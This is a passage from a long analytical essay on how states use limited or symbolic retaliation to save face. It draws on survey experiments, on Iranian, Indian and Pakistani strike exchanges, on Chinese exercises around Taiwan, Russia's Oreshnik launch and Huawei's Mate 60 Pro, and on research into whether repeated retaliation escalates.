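In both exchanges, the government that held back had lost no citizens in the latest strike. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, measured how strongly such deaths affect public opinion. In February 2016, they had 1,761 Americans, recruited online, read one of five versions of a dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. Respondents then answered questions about how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

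| What respondents read | Willing to use force |
| --- | --- |
| Background to the dispute only | 40% |
| China shot down an American plane and killed the pilot | 64% |
| A Chinese plane nearly hit an American one | 46% |
| A Chinese plane hit an American one and killed the pilot | 58% |
| An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm | No significant change from background only |

The shootdown also raised the share who would accept at least a low risk of war, from 42% to 58%, and the share who would accept some military deaths, from 27% to 38%.

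The most useful comparison for judging a counterblow is between the near miss and the collision. In both versions the Chinese pilot makes several dangerously close passes, and whether the planes touch is a matter of chance. Support for force was 12 percentage points higher when the American pilot died, although respondents in the two groups had similar opinions of China's intentions and military strength. The collision had therefore not simply persuaded people that China was more hostile.

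In the experiment, respondents who read about the shootdown or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. Reading about a pilot's death in a storm had no such effect, so people were reacting to harm done by an enemy and not just to the loss of a pilot. A missile that defenders shoot down is like the experiment's near miss, because the enemy has behaved just as badly but killed nobody. If the experiment is a good guide, air defences protect a leader from pressure at home as well as protecting the people under the missiles.

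Officials understood this long before anyone ran a survey. Dafoe and colleagues recall that in 1910 the French general Ferdinand Foch was asked what the smallest useful British force would be. He answered that one soldier would be enough, and that the French would make sure he was killed.

The collision had weaker effects on the other measures, and its effects on tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war were not statistically significant. The scenario also differs from a counterblow because no respondents read that their own country had struck first. People who know their government started an exchange may be more willing to let the other side strike last, or they may be just as angry.

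### Helping the enemy's leader to back down

The retaliating state can try to reduce this pressure on its enemy. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) asked whether an opponent can make it easier for a leader to back down after a public threat. He gave 1,531 Americans a version of Tomz's story, in which the American president threatens to push an invader out but does nothing. One group read only the story, while each of the other five read an additional sentence before learning that the president had backed down.

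The effects in the table are statistical estimates from the appendix to *Untying Hands*, converted into odds ratios. A figure of 2.0 means the odds of a more favourable rating were twice as high as in the group that read no extra sentence.

| Additional sentence | Odds of higher approval of the president | Odds of a better view of the effect on America's reputation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The invader threatened to make intervention very costly | 1.6 | 1.5 |
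| The invader promised to cooperate on regional stability after the war | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The invader said the conflict concerned only the two countries | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| The UN secretary-general called unilateral intervention inappropriate | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Military experts said intervention would be very costly | 1.7 | 1.4 |

All five sentences helped the president, though the gain of 1.3 is only weakly significant, and the differences in approval are too small to show which sentence worked best. The last two worked about as well as the others, even though they did not come from the invader. Perhaps almost any reason makes people more willing to forgive a retreat, whoever gives it. An opponent can still help by supplying a reason when the leader has no good one of his own.

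In its statement during the April 2024 attack, Iran sent messages similar to all three of the invader's. It threatened to respond more harshly if Israel struck again, offered to treat the matter as closed, and told the United States to stay out of the conflict between Iran and Israel.

The threat was the riskiest of these messages. In the Chinese survey by Quek and Johnston, American military threats made it harder for China's leaders to back down, whereas the invader's threat made it easier for the American president. The two surveys differ in country and scenario, so it is hard to say why the results differ. A retaliating state that doesn't know how its enemy's public will react would be safer offering reassurance, which worked about as well as the threat among Americans.

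### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

Whether the counterblow kills any of the first attacker's citizens is the factor most consistently linked to how the first attacker responds. The first attacker held back, or answered lightly, after five of the counterblows described so far: Pakistan's strike on India in 2019, Iran's on al-Asad in 2020, Pakistan's on Iran in January 2024, and Iran's on Israel that April and on Al Udeid in 2025. None of those strikes is known to have killed a citizen of the first attacker. But five cases are few, and none of them shows what happens when a similar counterblow does kill the first attacker's citizens. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 killed people on both sides and escalated, but it differed from the other cases in many ways. Nixon's restraint after 31 Americans were killed shows that deaths do not always force a leader to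 retaliate.

Two cases, April 2024 and June 2025, support the idea that a successful defence makes it easier for the first attacker to let the counterblow stand. In both, interceptions were also the main reason that few people were in danger of dying, so we cannot separate the effect of a visible defensive victory from the effect of having no deaths. At al-Asad, the troops took shelter while the missiles landed, and the United States still held back.

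The evidence on home politics is more mixed. Koh contrasts Nixon, who was politically secure in his first months in office, with South Korea's president Lee Myung-bak, who was weaker at home and whose forces fired back when North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010. The comparison rests on two cases, both involving North Korea, and in neither was the attack a reply to a strike. Netanyahu fits the pattern poorly. Ben Gvir, a minister in his cabinet, demanded an overwhelming response, but Netanyahu chose a small one, probably because he needed American support more than Ben Gvir's approval.

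Private contact accompanied all three Iranian counterblows. In April 2024 Russia also passed a message to Israel that Iran did not want escalation, according to Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov. But in May 2025 American officials were talking to India and Pakistan while the attacks grew. Governments talk during most crises, including those that get worse, so contact alone does little to predict whether the first attacker will let the counterblow stand.

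### Does restraint invite another attack?

The main objection to letting a counterblow stand is that the retaliating state or an observer may conclude that it can attack again without suffering much. This is Schelling's worry about reputation, and Dafoe and colleagues add that it can make a state risk war over something that matters little in itself. Salami's promise to answer every Israeli attack gave Israel a specific reason to worry. If Israel had done nothing after 14 April, Iranian commanders might have decided that they could fire 300 weapons at it whenever it killed one of their officers.

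Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought the strike near Isfahan had dealt with this problem by letting Iran absorb the blow while signalling that its barrage had failed to deter Israel. The signal was clearest to Iran's commanders, who knew what had happened to their radar. But other governments and militias could see that Iran had attacked Israel directly for the first time and had apparently suffered little in return. Iran fired on Israel again that October, but only after further Israeli attacks on its allies, so the second barrage is weak evidence that Israel's restraint in April had encouraged Iran.

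A first attacker also has less reason to worry about looking weak than a state that did not start the exchange. By mid-April Israel had killed seven Iranian officers and lost nobody, so it could have stopped there while ahead. But after that result, Israel might also be tempted to kill more officers if it expected Iran's next response to be as easy to stop. After the Isfahan strike, Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, asked what would happen when Israel next hit Iranians in Syria, and said nobody yet knew where Iran's new red lines were.

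## Can an exercise, a weapons test or a new product replace a strike?

The retaliatory strikes described so far all involved firing at the enemy's territory or forces. A government can also try to save face without firing at anyone, by holding an exercise off the enemy's coast, testing a bomb, or unveiling a technology that the enemy had tried to keep from it. Such a display is a demonstrative substitute when it takes the place of a retaliatory strike.

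A display is easy to see, and the government controls its timing and size. On television, a missile launch looks much the same whether the missile is heading for an air base or for empty sea. Unlike Iran's missiles at Al Udeid, a missile fired into the sea doesn't depend on the enemy's interceptors to prevent deaths. A display is also harder to discredit, because nobody expects an exercise to kill enemy soldiers.

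An exercise, a weapons test or a new product does the enemy little or no harm, so it may not satisfy people who want revenge. The surveys described earlier found that some voters will accept sanctions in place of war, but those respondents had not just seen their own country bombed.

That gap also affects the four cases below. Pakistan was responding to a rival's nuclear tests, China to a politician's visit, and the Chinese company Huawei to trade restrictions. None of these had killed anyone, and there is little sign that a strike would otherwise have followed. Russia was responding to missiles that had landed on its territory, and it fired a real missile at a city. Displays may therefore work better as a response to an insult or another display than as a response to bombing.

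### Pakistan's nuclear tests, May 1998

India exploded nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced five tests in all. Pakistan had long been able to build a bomb but had never tested one. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had good reasons to hold back. Bill Clinton phoned him several times to urge restraint, according to CISS, an Islamabad think-tank. Clinton wanted Pakistan to take "the political and moral high ground", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter five* (1999). Pakistan's economy was already in trouble, and further sanctions could cripple it for years. Holding back would also have brought Pakistan substantial benefits.

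On 28 May Pakistan carried out underground tests in Balochistan. Sharif announced five explosions, the same number as India. Physics World's *Pakistan retaliates with nuclear tests* (1998) reported that day that seismic stations had confirmed only two, but seismographs cannot easily separate bombs that explode at the same moment, so Sharif may have been right. Like the 14 missiles that Iran said it fired at Al Udeid, the matching number suggested that the two sides were now even. Another test two days later took Pakistan's total to six.

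"Today we have settled the score with India," Sharif said (Acronym Institute, *Statements by Pakistan*). In his television address he gave a more defensive explanation, which foreign governments could also hear. He said that India had changed the region's "equilibrium" (Zehra, 1998, *Domestic Pressure Forces Nuclear Tests*) and blamed other countries for failing to support sanctions against India.

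Sharif later said, "we had no choice because of public pressure", according to the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times. Politicians often blame the public for decisions with bad consequences, so his word alone proves little. But Zehra attributed the tests to domestic pressure on the day they took place, and Sharif gave up foreign rewards and risked sanctions to carry them out. Either the pressure was strong or he thought a proven bomb was worth the sacrifice and the risk, and probably both were true.

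The exchange of tests ended there, and neither India nor Pakistan has exploded a nuclear device since. But the tests did not settle the dispute, and the two countries went on to compete over missiles. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998), an official Pakistani statement announced that the long-range Ghauri missile was "already being capped with nuclear warheads", while India was ready to begin serial production of its Agni missile. In February 1999 the two prime ministers met in Lahore and promised to reduce the risk of nuclear war. By that May their armies were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir.

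### China's answer to Nancy Pelosi

China claims self-governing Taiwan and objects to its official contact with other countries. On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei despite Chinese warnings. She was the most senior American official to visit in 25 years, according to the Australian think-tank ASPI's *Tracker of China's military exercises around Taiwan*.

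Within hours, China's state news agency published the dates and coordinates of exercises in six zones around Taiwan (Rahmat and Kadidal, 2022, *China conducts expansive military drills around Taiwan in wake of Pelosi's visit*). The exercises would begin on 4 August, the day after Pelosi left. Ships and airliners had time to avoid the area, and China could act angrily without any risk of hitting her plane.

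The Chinese armed forces then launched 11 ballistic missiles. Some flew over Taiwan, and several reportedly fell in waters where Japan has economic rights. But Chinese aircraft stayed out of the main island's airspace and warships out of its territorial waters, at least until 8 August, according to CSIS, a Washington think-tank. On the first afternoon a military spokesman announced that the live firing was complete and reopened the airspace, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* (2026), an Indian study of the exercises. He thereby declared the most dangerous part over, though the manoeuvres continued.

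China's defence ministry described the operations as "countermeasures". According to MEMRI's *Chinese Media Outlet* (2022), a Chinese media outlet listed "ten breakthroughs" by the armed forces and told readers at home that the will of the people could not be defied. Chinese officials did not need to hide what they told one audience from the other, as Iran had to with its advance warnings, because a government loses nothing when people know that it only held an exercise.

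Pelosi's visit to Taiwan may explain the timing of the PLA's exercises better than their content. The Heritage Foundation's *PLA Exercises After Pelosi Taiwan Visit Were Largely Pre-Planned* argues that they were partly an effort to improve military training. That is plausible, since no armed force can design an operation of that size from scratch in two days.

The most lasting change was that China stopped observing the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. The United States drew the line during the Cold War, and both sides had observed it in practice, although Beijing never explicitly endorsed it, according to The China Story's *Buckle Up*. During the August exercises, Chinese ships and aircraft crossed it regularly, the Associated Press (2022) reported. Chinese aircraft still crossed it 137 times in November 2026, a month with no named exercise, according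 to Connell's *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (2026).

### How the exercises changed

China held five large named exercises around Taiwan between 2023 and 2025. *Timeline* (Jiang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, pairs such exercises with the acts that supposedly provoked them. The counts in the table come from *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* (Tang, 2026), which compiled them from Taiwanese defence ministry reports.

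| Exercise | Provocation, in Beijing's view | Days | Aircraft sorties | Naval vessels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in the United States | 3 | 232 | 32 |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | Inauguration speech by Taiwan's new president, Lai Ching-te | 2 | 111 | 46 |
| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | 1 | 153 | 14 |
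| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Lai called China a hostile force and announced 17 security measures | 2 | 135 | 38 |
| Justice Mission-2025, December 2025 | An $11.1 billion American arms sale to Taiwan | 3 | 210 | 48 |

The number of aircraft and ships did not rise steadily. The April 2023 exercise had more flights than any later one, but the busiest single day was in October 2024.

It is clearer that the exercises have moved closer to Taiwan. Justice Mission covered the largest area of any named exercise. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, count eight zones, five of which extended into Taiwan's territorial waters. One came within five nautical miles of the southern coast. Chinese forces fired 27 rockets into the sea, and ten reportedly landed within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan, closer than in any earlier live-fire exercise. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracking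 China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* that the exercise affected 857 international flights.

China also held back in some ways. No Chinese ship entered Taiwan's territorial waters, no ballistic missile flew over the island, and no aircraft carrier took part. Tang adds that China had used all the general locations before, and that some of the 2022 zones were also very close to the coast.

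Activity between exercises also grew. From May 2024 to December 2025, Chinese aircraft averaged 319 entries a month into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. Lin and colleagues calculate that this was 129% more than before Lai took office, implying an earlier average of about 139. The monthly average of naval vessels reported rose by 42%, from 156 to 221.

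Flights have since fallen. Connell counts between 173 and 294 a month from January to November 2026, including flights that stayed outside the zone, so every month was below the earlier average. Naval activity held up better, averaging 7.67 vessels a day in November, or about 230 for the month.

Beijing seems to adjust these flights to the political calendar. They averaged only four a day in the week around an international summit that China hosted in November 2026, and Taiwan detected none on the day of its local elections.

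### A threat or a punishment?

The "A" in Strait Thunder-2025A implied that a "B" would follow, and many observers expected it after Lai's National Day speech in October 2025. Lai left out his usual statement that Taiwan and China are "not subordinate to each other", and no exercise followed. Lin and colleagues think the omission was one of several reasons; another was the Trump administration's caution about Taiwan at the time. Reed and colleagues describe the exercises as an increasingly "conditional punishment" for particular acts. If they are right, Lai may have avoided an exercise by choosing his words, and China's displays had some of the coercive effect expected of a strike.

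The calm lasted about two months. In December, after the arms sale, China held an exercise called Justice Mission. Official posters showed Chinese forces cutting off Taiwan's supplies. Officials warned foreigners not to interfere, while telling the people of Taiwan that both sides of the strait were "one family". The armed forces also released footage that supposedly showed one of their drones near Taipei, but Taiwan's defence ministry said no drone had entered its airspace.

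Donald Trump said he "wasn't worried". That response resembles his dismissal of Iran's missiles at Al Udeid, and it let the exercise pass without an American show of force. But the State Department told China to "cease military pressure".

### Why Taiwan cannot treat an exercise as theatre

Military displays also train the forces that carry them out, so Taiwan has to plan for the possibility that China is practising for war. In April 2025 Chinese rocket crews fired at targets, some of which resembled a gas terminal in the Taiwanese port of Kaohsiung. The crews were sending Taiwan a message and also learning how to destroy its energy supply. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW 2025) says that the Justice Mission exercise rehearsed parts of a campaign to isolate the island.

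Tang goes further and argues that China practised seizing the Penghu Islands, off Taiwan's west coast, and parts of eastern Taiwan. The evidence for the east is fairly direct, since Chinese state media described an amphibious assault ship and its escorts practising raids and the capture of ports there. Tang's claim about Penghu is more of an inference, based on which branches of the armed forces took part in the shooting off southwestern Taiwan and how far the rockets flew.

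He also thinks that some rockets may have gone north because firing them all towards Penghu could have looked like a real attack. If so, Chinese planners had the same worry as Iran's in April 2024 and June 2025, even though they meant to hit only water. An exercise can be more alarming than a small strike, because a fleet that has surrounded an island for practice is already in position to blockade it, while Iran's 14 missiles posed no further threat once they had landed. Chinese state media called Justice Mission a "snap exercise", but Taiwan's defence ministry said its intelligence agencies had noticed preparations several days earlier, which presumably made the fleet's arrival less frightening.

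China has also begun to operate on a large scale without announcing an exercise. In December 2024, after Lai stopped in Hawaii and Guam, it deployed about 90 naval and coastguard vessels without naming the operation. In early November 2026, more than 100 vessels gathered in the western Pacific, according to a Taiwanese official quoted in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said this deployment was larger than Justice Mission, and compared China to a robber who lets a bank teller see the shape of a gun in his coat without setting off the alarm.

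Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, doubts that the surge was a single exercise and thinks several operations probably overlapped. Either way, it was not a public show of force in place of a strike, since China announced no exercise and said its aircraft carrier was on "routine" drills not directed at any country. Beijing may now care more about training and quiet pressure than about being seen to answer each insult.

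### Russia's Oreshnik missile

In November 2024 the United States and Britain let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, and Ukraine did so on the 19th and 20th. President Vladimir Putin lowered Russia's declared threshold for using nuclear weapons, a step many saw as retaliation, according to The Moscow Times (2024). On 21 November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

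The launch was a weapons test, a strike on Ukraine and a public display of force. Putin said on television that the missile was experimental and had carried a non-nuclear warhead. He warned that Russia could use it against military sites in countries whose missiles Ukraine was firing into Russia (Michigan Public, 2024). Russians could see the launch as an answer to the West, although the missile landed in Ukraine.

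Russia also warned Washington. The Kremlin's spokesman said that an "automatic notification" went out 30 minutes before the launch, and an American official confirmed that it had come through nuclear risk reduction channels, according to Meduza (2024). The warning went to the United States, not to the people of Dnipro, and half an hour is little time to evacuate anyone. Unlike Iran's warning before Al Udeid, which helped to protect the people at the target, it probably served mainly to stop the Americans from mistaking the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

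Russia fired nine missiles at Dnipro that day, including the Oreshnik, according to Ukrainian air force figures in OSW (2024), a report by a Warsaw research centre. The Institute for the Study of War pointed out, in an assessment summarised in Euromaidan Press' *ISW*, that earlier Russian strikes on the city had done more damage. The institute thought the missile's separating warheads were meant to "amplify the spectacle" and imply a nuclear threat. The launch is a borderline case because the Oreshnik was largely a display, but Russia added it to an ordinary attack instead of replacing one with it.

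The Oreshnik launch helped avoid a wider war, or at least did no harm, but it did not change Western policy. The Pentagon said the same day that it would keep sending weapons to Ukraine and had not adjusted its nuclear posture, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*.

By September 2026, Russia had fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine three times, and a member of its parliament was threatening a fourth launch in revenge for a naval drone attack on Sochi (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported Putin as saying that Russia had picked a target where it was convenient to see the results when it struck Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv. If that was true, Russia was using a city's outskirts as a test range, and each show of force was also helping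 its engineers improve the weapon.

Russia also continued its conventional attacks. CNA's *Russia pummels Ukraine after Putin vowed 'painful' attack* (2026) reports that a mass Russian missile and drone attack killed people in November 2026, after Putin had promised a "painful" one.

### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

The United States had spent several years cutting off Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, from advanced chips. On 29 August 2023 Huawei quietly began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. It probably contained a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, more advanced than American officials had wanted China to be able to make. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department enforces the restrictions, was in Beijing that day. *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald, 2023) reports that she had just refused a request from Chinese leaders to ease export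 controls.

Sources disagree about whether anyone chose the date because of her visit. ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agrees with the China analyst Bill Bishop that the launch was an "orchestrated snub". Huawei did put the phone on sale almost a month before its official launch event on 25 September, which is odd. But analysts quoted in CNN's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones* (2023) thought the company had probably not timed the sale for the visit. The consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that Huawei wanted to win customers before Apple released the iPhone 15. According to Verdict, China's foreign ministry said the date was Huawei's own decision, but it would have said so either way.

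No public document or insider's account shows that the date was meant as a message. A phone and its chip take far longer to develop than a diplomatic trip takes to plan, so the visit could have affected only when Huawei revealed them. The commercial explanation sufficiently explains an early sale, though the political one remains possible.

The patriotic reading of the launch is much better documented, but it came afterwards. Chinese social media users made Raimondo the phone's mock spokesperson to suggest that American pressure had helped China innovate, according to Global Voices (2023). Huawei's supporters could present the launch as a national victory whatever its managers intended, and Huawei encouraged them with the advertising slogan "leading by a long shot". A government can benefit from such a display without ordering it, and can truthfully deny responsibility if the other side complains.

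Raimondo said she was "upset" by the timing. In October she called reports about the chip "incredibly disturbing" and told senators she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls, according to *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (Lim, 2023). Later that month the United States tightened its rules on chip exports to China, though officials had started working on the changes before the phone appeared.

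The following year Raimondo argued that the same chip showed the controls were working, because it was less advanced than American ones, Businessworld reported. Both countries could therefore claim the phone as a success. But neither view gave Washington a reason to relax the controls, since it could argue for tightening them if the Chinese chip was good and for keeping them if it was poor.

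## Do symbolic retaliations grow with repetition?

China's exercises have moved closer to Taiwan since 2022, and India has struck deeper into Pakistan each time it has attacked since 2016. Both may be examples of threshold erosion, in which each limited retaliation makes a larger one seem normal or necessary next time. If the process is common, a government that saves face in one crisis may be making the next one more dangerous. But retaliation can also grow because the attacks that provoke it have grown, so a series of ever larger strikes does not prove that repetition caused the increase.

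### Five ways a limit can wear away

People at home get used to the scale of the last retaliation. After Indian jets bombed Balakot in 2019, another commando raid just across the Line of Control would have looked weak. In *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises*, Levin-Banchik (2021) describes a related pressure that she calls population fatigue. People worn down by repeated attacks want a blow hard enough to end the attacks, and a leader who holds back will suffer for it if they resume. She studied crises between pairs of states from 1918 to 2010 and found that military hostility shortly before a crisis raised the odds of severe violence during it by more than half.

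The enemy also adapts its defences. Suppose a government wants nine missiles to land, about as many as hit Israeli bases in April 2024. Against defences that stop 97% of missiles, it has to fire 300. If it thinks the defences have improved to 99%, it has to fire 900, but if they still stop only 97%, 27 will land. It could instead switch to weapons that are harder to stop, but that would also give it less control over the result.

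An enemy may take restraint for weakness. Levin-Banchik found more support for this explanation than for fatigue. She argues that a state that often uses a little force sets a baseline, so if it holds back in a crisis, its enemy may think it has lost its nerve and demand more. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, point out that restraint can also help, because it makes a government's promises more believable, though it makes its threats less so. In 300 crises from 1963 to 2019, they found that governments were more likely to reciprocate both restraint and violence when the stakes were low.

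Governments seem to learn from failure to be tougher. In *When Will They Ever Learn?*, Leng (1983) examined six pairs of states that each went through three successive crises, and found that they tended to bargain more coercively after a crisis that had gone badly. He expected governments to repeat what had worked. If they do, letting both sides believe they won might slow threshold erosion. But the sample is small, and Leng later concluded in *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* that the lessons long-term rivals drew from their crises mostly increased hostility in the next one.

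Lastly, each side may see its own blow as smaller than the one it received. Two governments that meant only to get even would then escalate.

### The finger-press experiment

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) describes a laboratory experiment that produced this kind of escalation. Two volunteers each rested a left index finger in a mould, under a lever fitted with a force sensor. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one volunteer's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers for three seconds at a time. The researchers had told each volunteer to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

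The force rose quickly in all six pairs, by an average of 38% per turn. Eight such rises would multiply the force by 1.38⁸, or about 13, taking it from 0.25 to about 3.3 newtons. That increase of about 3.0 newtons is close to the measured average increase of 3.2.

They then tested 12 other people alone. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the right hand. They consistently pressed too hard, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensation the body's own movement will cause and cancels part of it, so a force people generate themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* later confirmed that the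 error appears with direct touch but not with a joystick or slider.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert applied the experiment to Israel's bombing of Lebanon in an essay, *He Who Cast the First Stone Probably Didn't* (2006), reposted by Psychology of Pain. He observed that people accept a punch if it answers an earlier one and is no harder, but that they are bad at judging whether either condition is met.

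This is only an analogy for states. A minister who orders a missile strike does not feel it land, so he resembles the person using the joystick, who matched the force with little error. Governments can also count craters, wait for weeks, respond with less force or not respond at all, whereas the volunteers had to match each press.

Governments do misjudge their own attacks, but for other reasons. They know which targets they chose to spare, while their enemy sees only what they hit. The two sides also disagree about when an exchange began, as Washington and Tehran did in the summer of 2026. *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation* notes that such disagreement is common.

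### Iran's operations from 2024 to 2026

If repetition alone made retaliation grow, each Iranian operation should have been larger than the one before.

| Iranian operation | Weapons | Notice | Targets | Deaths | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against Israel, April 2024 | About 320 drones and missiles | Days of signals | Mainly air bases | None | One small strike |
| Against Israel, October 2024 | About 200 ballistic missiles | Little or none | Air bases, intelligence headquarters | One or two | Several hours of air raids |
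| Against Israel, June 2025 | About 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones over 12 days | None | Bases, cities, a refinery | About 30 | Continued bombing until the ceasefire |
| Against the United States, June 2025 | 14 to 19 missiles | Hours | Al Udeid Air Base | None | None |
| Against Israel, the United States and Gulf states, from February 2026 | Repeated waves of missiles and drones | General threats | Bases, airports, hotels, shipping | Six American soldiers in one strike, others in Israel and the Gulf | Weeks of bombing, then a blockade |

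The growth in Iran's retaliation between April and October 2024 fits the theory well. On 31 July an explosion in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, who was there for President Masoud Pezeshkian's inauguration. Iran blamed Israel and vowed revenge, but waited two months. On 27 September Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and an Iranian general in Beirut. Pezeshkian complained that Western governments had falsely promised a ceasefire in Gaza if Iran held back, and on 1 October Iran attacked Israel.

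This time Iran left out the slow drones that had given Israel hours of warning in April. Satellite images showed about 30 impacts at Nevatim air base, up from a handful at most in April. Even so, the only well-documented death was that of a Palestinian man near Jericho who was hit by part of a falling missile.

Israel's reply was also much bigger than in April. On 26 October its aircraft attacked air defences and missile factories in several provinces, killing four soldiers and a civilian. But Israel spared oil facilities and the main nuclear sites, and had reportedly told Iran beforehand, through intermediaries, what it would hit. Iranian officials called the damage limited. They threatened a third operation for months but did not carry it out until Israel attacked again the following June.

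From then on, the size of Iran's retaliation depended heavily on who had attacked it and what it had suffered. It did not retaliate for the October raids, although they were the heaviest Israeli attack on Iran until then. In June 2025 it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, which was bombing it every day, but no more than about 20 at American forces. That was close to the 16 it had fired at American bases in Iraq five years earlier, even though the United States had now bombed Iran itself.

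The attacks on Iran grew much more steadily. Israel killed seven officers at a consular building, then the leaders of Iran's allies, then many of Iran's commanders in a 12-day war. In February 2026 Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader. Restraint may therefore have eroded mostly on the side of the first attacker, which found that each attack had milder consequences than it had feared and tried a larger one. Iran's escalation is easier to explain as a response to these attacks than as a habit.

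### India's strikes of 2016, 2019 and 2025

India's strikes on Pakistan make a more regular series.

| Indian operation | Weapons | Notice | Targets | Deaths | Pakistan's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | Commandos on foot | Hotline call afterwards | Camps just across the Line of Control | India gave no exact figure; Pakistan said two soldiers | None |
| February 2019 | Bombs from jets | None beforehand | One site in Pakistan proper | More than 250 according to India's ruling party; none according to Pakistan | Air raid on open ground, one jet shot down |
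| May 2025 | Missiles, bombs and drones | None beforehand | Nine sites, then radars and air bases | India said over 100 militants in the first strikes; Pakistan said 40 civilians | Jets shot down, then drones and ballistic missiles |

The 2016 raid followed an attack on an army camp at Uri that killed 19 Indian soldiers. On 29 September, India announced that its troops had carried out "surgical strikes" against militants preparing to cross the Line of Control. The general who made the announcement said the operation was over and India planned no more. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place and said its two soldiers had died in ordinary cross-border firing. The denial left Pakistan's generals with nothing to avenge, while Indians could still celebrate a bold operation. This served both sides even better than Iran's denial of the Isfahan strike.

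The success of that arrangement may have made it hard to repeat. Pakistan could deny that commandos had crossed a remote hillside at night, but not that jets had bombed Balakot or that missiles had hit Punjab. India made each operation more visible to Indians, which also made it harder for Pakistan to ignore.

The number of Indians killed does not explain the growth. Militants killed 19 people at Uri, 40 at Pulwama and 26 at Pahalgam, but India did not strike Pakistan after gunmen killed 166 in Mumbai in 2008. Other changes might explain it. Narendra Modi came to power in 2014, India bought longer-range weapons, and the victims at Pahalgam were mostly tourists. Three operations in nine years are too few to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of repetition.

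On 12 May 2025, two days after the ceasefire, Modi announced what he called a new normal. India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and would make no distinction between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. He said India had only paused its operation. A promise like this could produce the audience costs Fearon described, because any future attack would test it. But the phrase "on its own terms" also left India some room to decide when and how hard to strike.

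India used that leeway six months later, after a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025, killing more than a dozen people. The Indian government called it a terrorist attack but did not formally accuse Pakistan or launch strikes. Modi's promise had not made retaliation automatic, at least when his government could decide whom to blame.

### Exchanges that did not grow

Israel and Hezbollah repeated a limited exchange with less bloodshed the second time. In January 2015 an Israeli strike in Syria killed several Hezbollah fighters and an Iranian general. Ten days later Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers, and both sides stopped. After Israeli strikes in August 2019, Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli army vehicle and claimed casualties. Nobody was hurt, but the Israeli army evacuated bandaged soldiers by helicopter, apparently to persuade Hezbollah that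 it had taken its revenge. The two sides did not begin a sustained conflict until October 2023, when Hezbollah started firing in support of Hamas.

An exchange can also end without being repeated. In October 2003 Israel bombed a suspected militant camp near Damascus, its first air raid on Syria in three decades, after a suicide bomber killed 21 people in Haifa. Syria threatened to respond but did not, and the crisis faded within two months. Levin-Banchik uses this case to ask whether the scarcity of earlier clashes between the two armies helped keep the peace. The Iranian and Pakistani strikes of January 2024 ended even faster, and neither government had much at stake in the border villages it hit, which fits what Beardsley and colleagues found.

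People remember crises that lead to war much better than those that fade, so lists of famous cases probably make threshold erosion look more common than it is. Calm between two governments may also mean only that one has decided to tolerate being bombed, as later Israeli strikes in Syria show.

### Did restraint bring on the 2026 war?

The United States and Israel started the war of 28 February 2026, so Iran's last retaliation did not begin the war. But if Iran's earlier restraint had convinced them that attacking Iran carried little risk, face-saving retaliation would have been a serious failure for Iran.

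There is some evidence for this. After Iran's 2025 strike on Al Udeid, American leaders knew that they could bomb Iran's most valued nuclear sites and lose only some communications equipment. *Strategic Calculations Behind US-Israeli Strikes on Iran*, an analysis from MEI, a Singapore research institute, judges that they probably did not foresee the scale of Iran's retaliation in 2026, which hit all six Gulf monarchies. The attackers may have expected a response more like those of 2020 or 2025.

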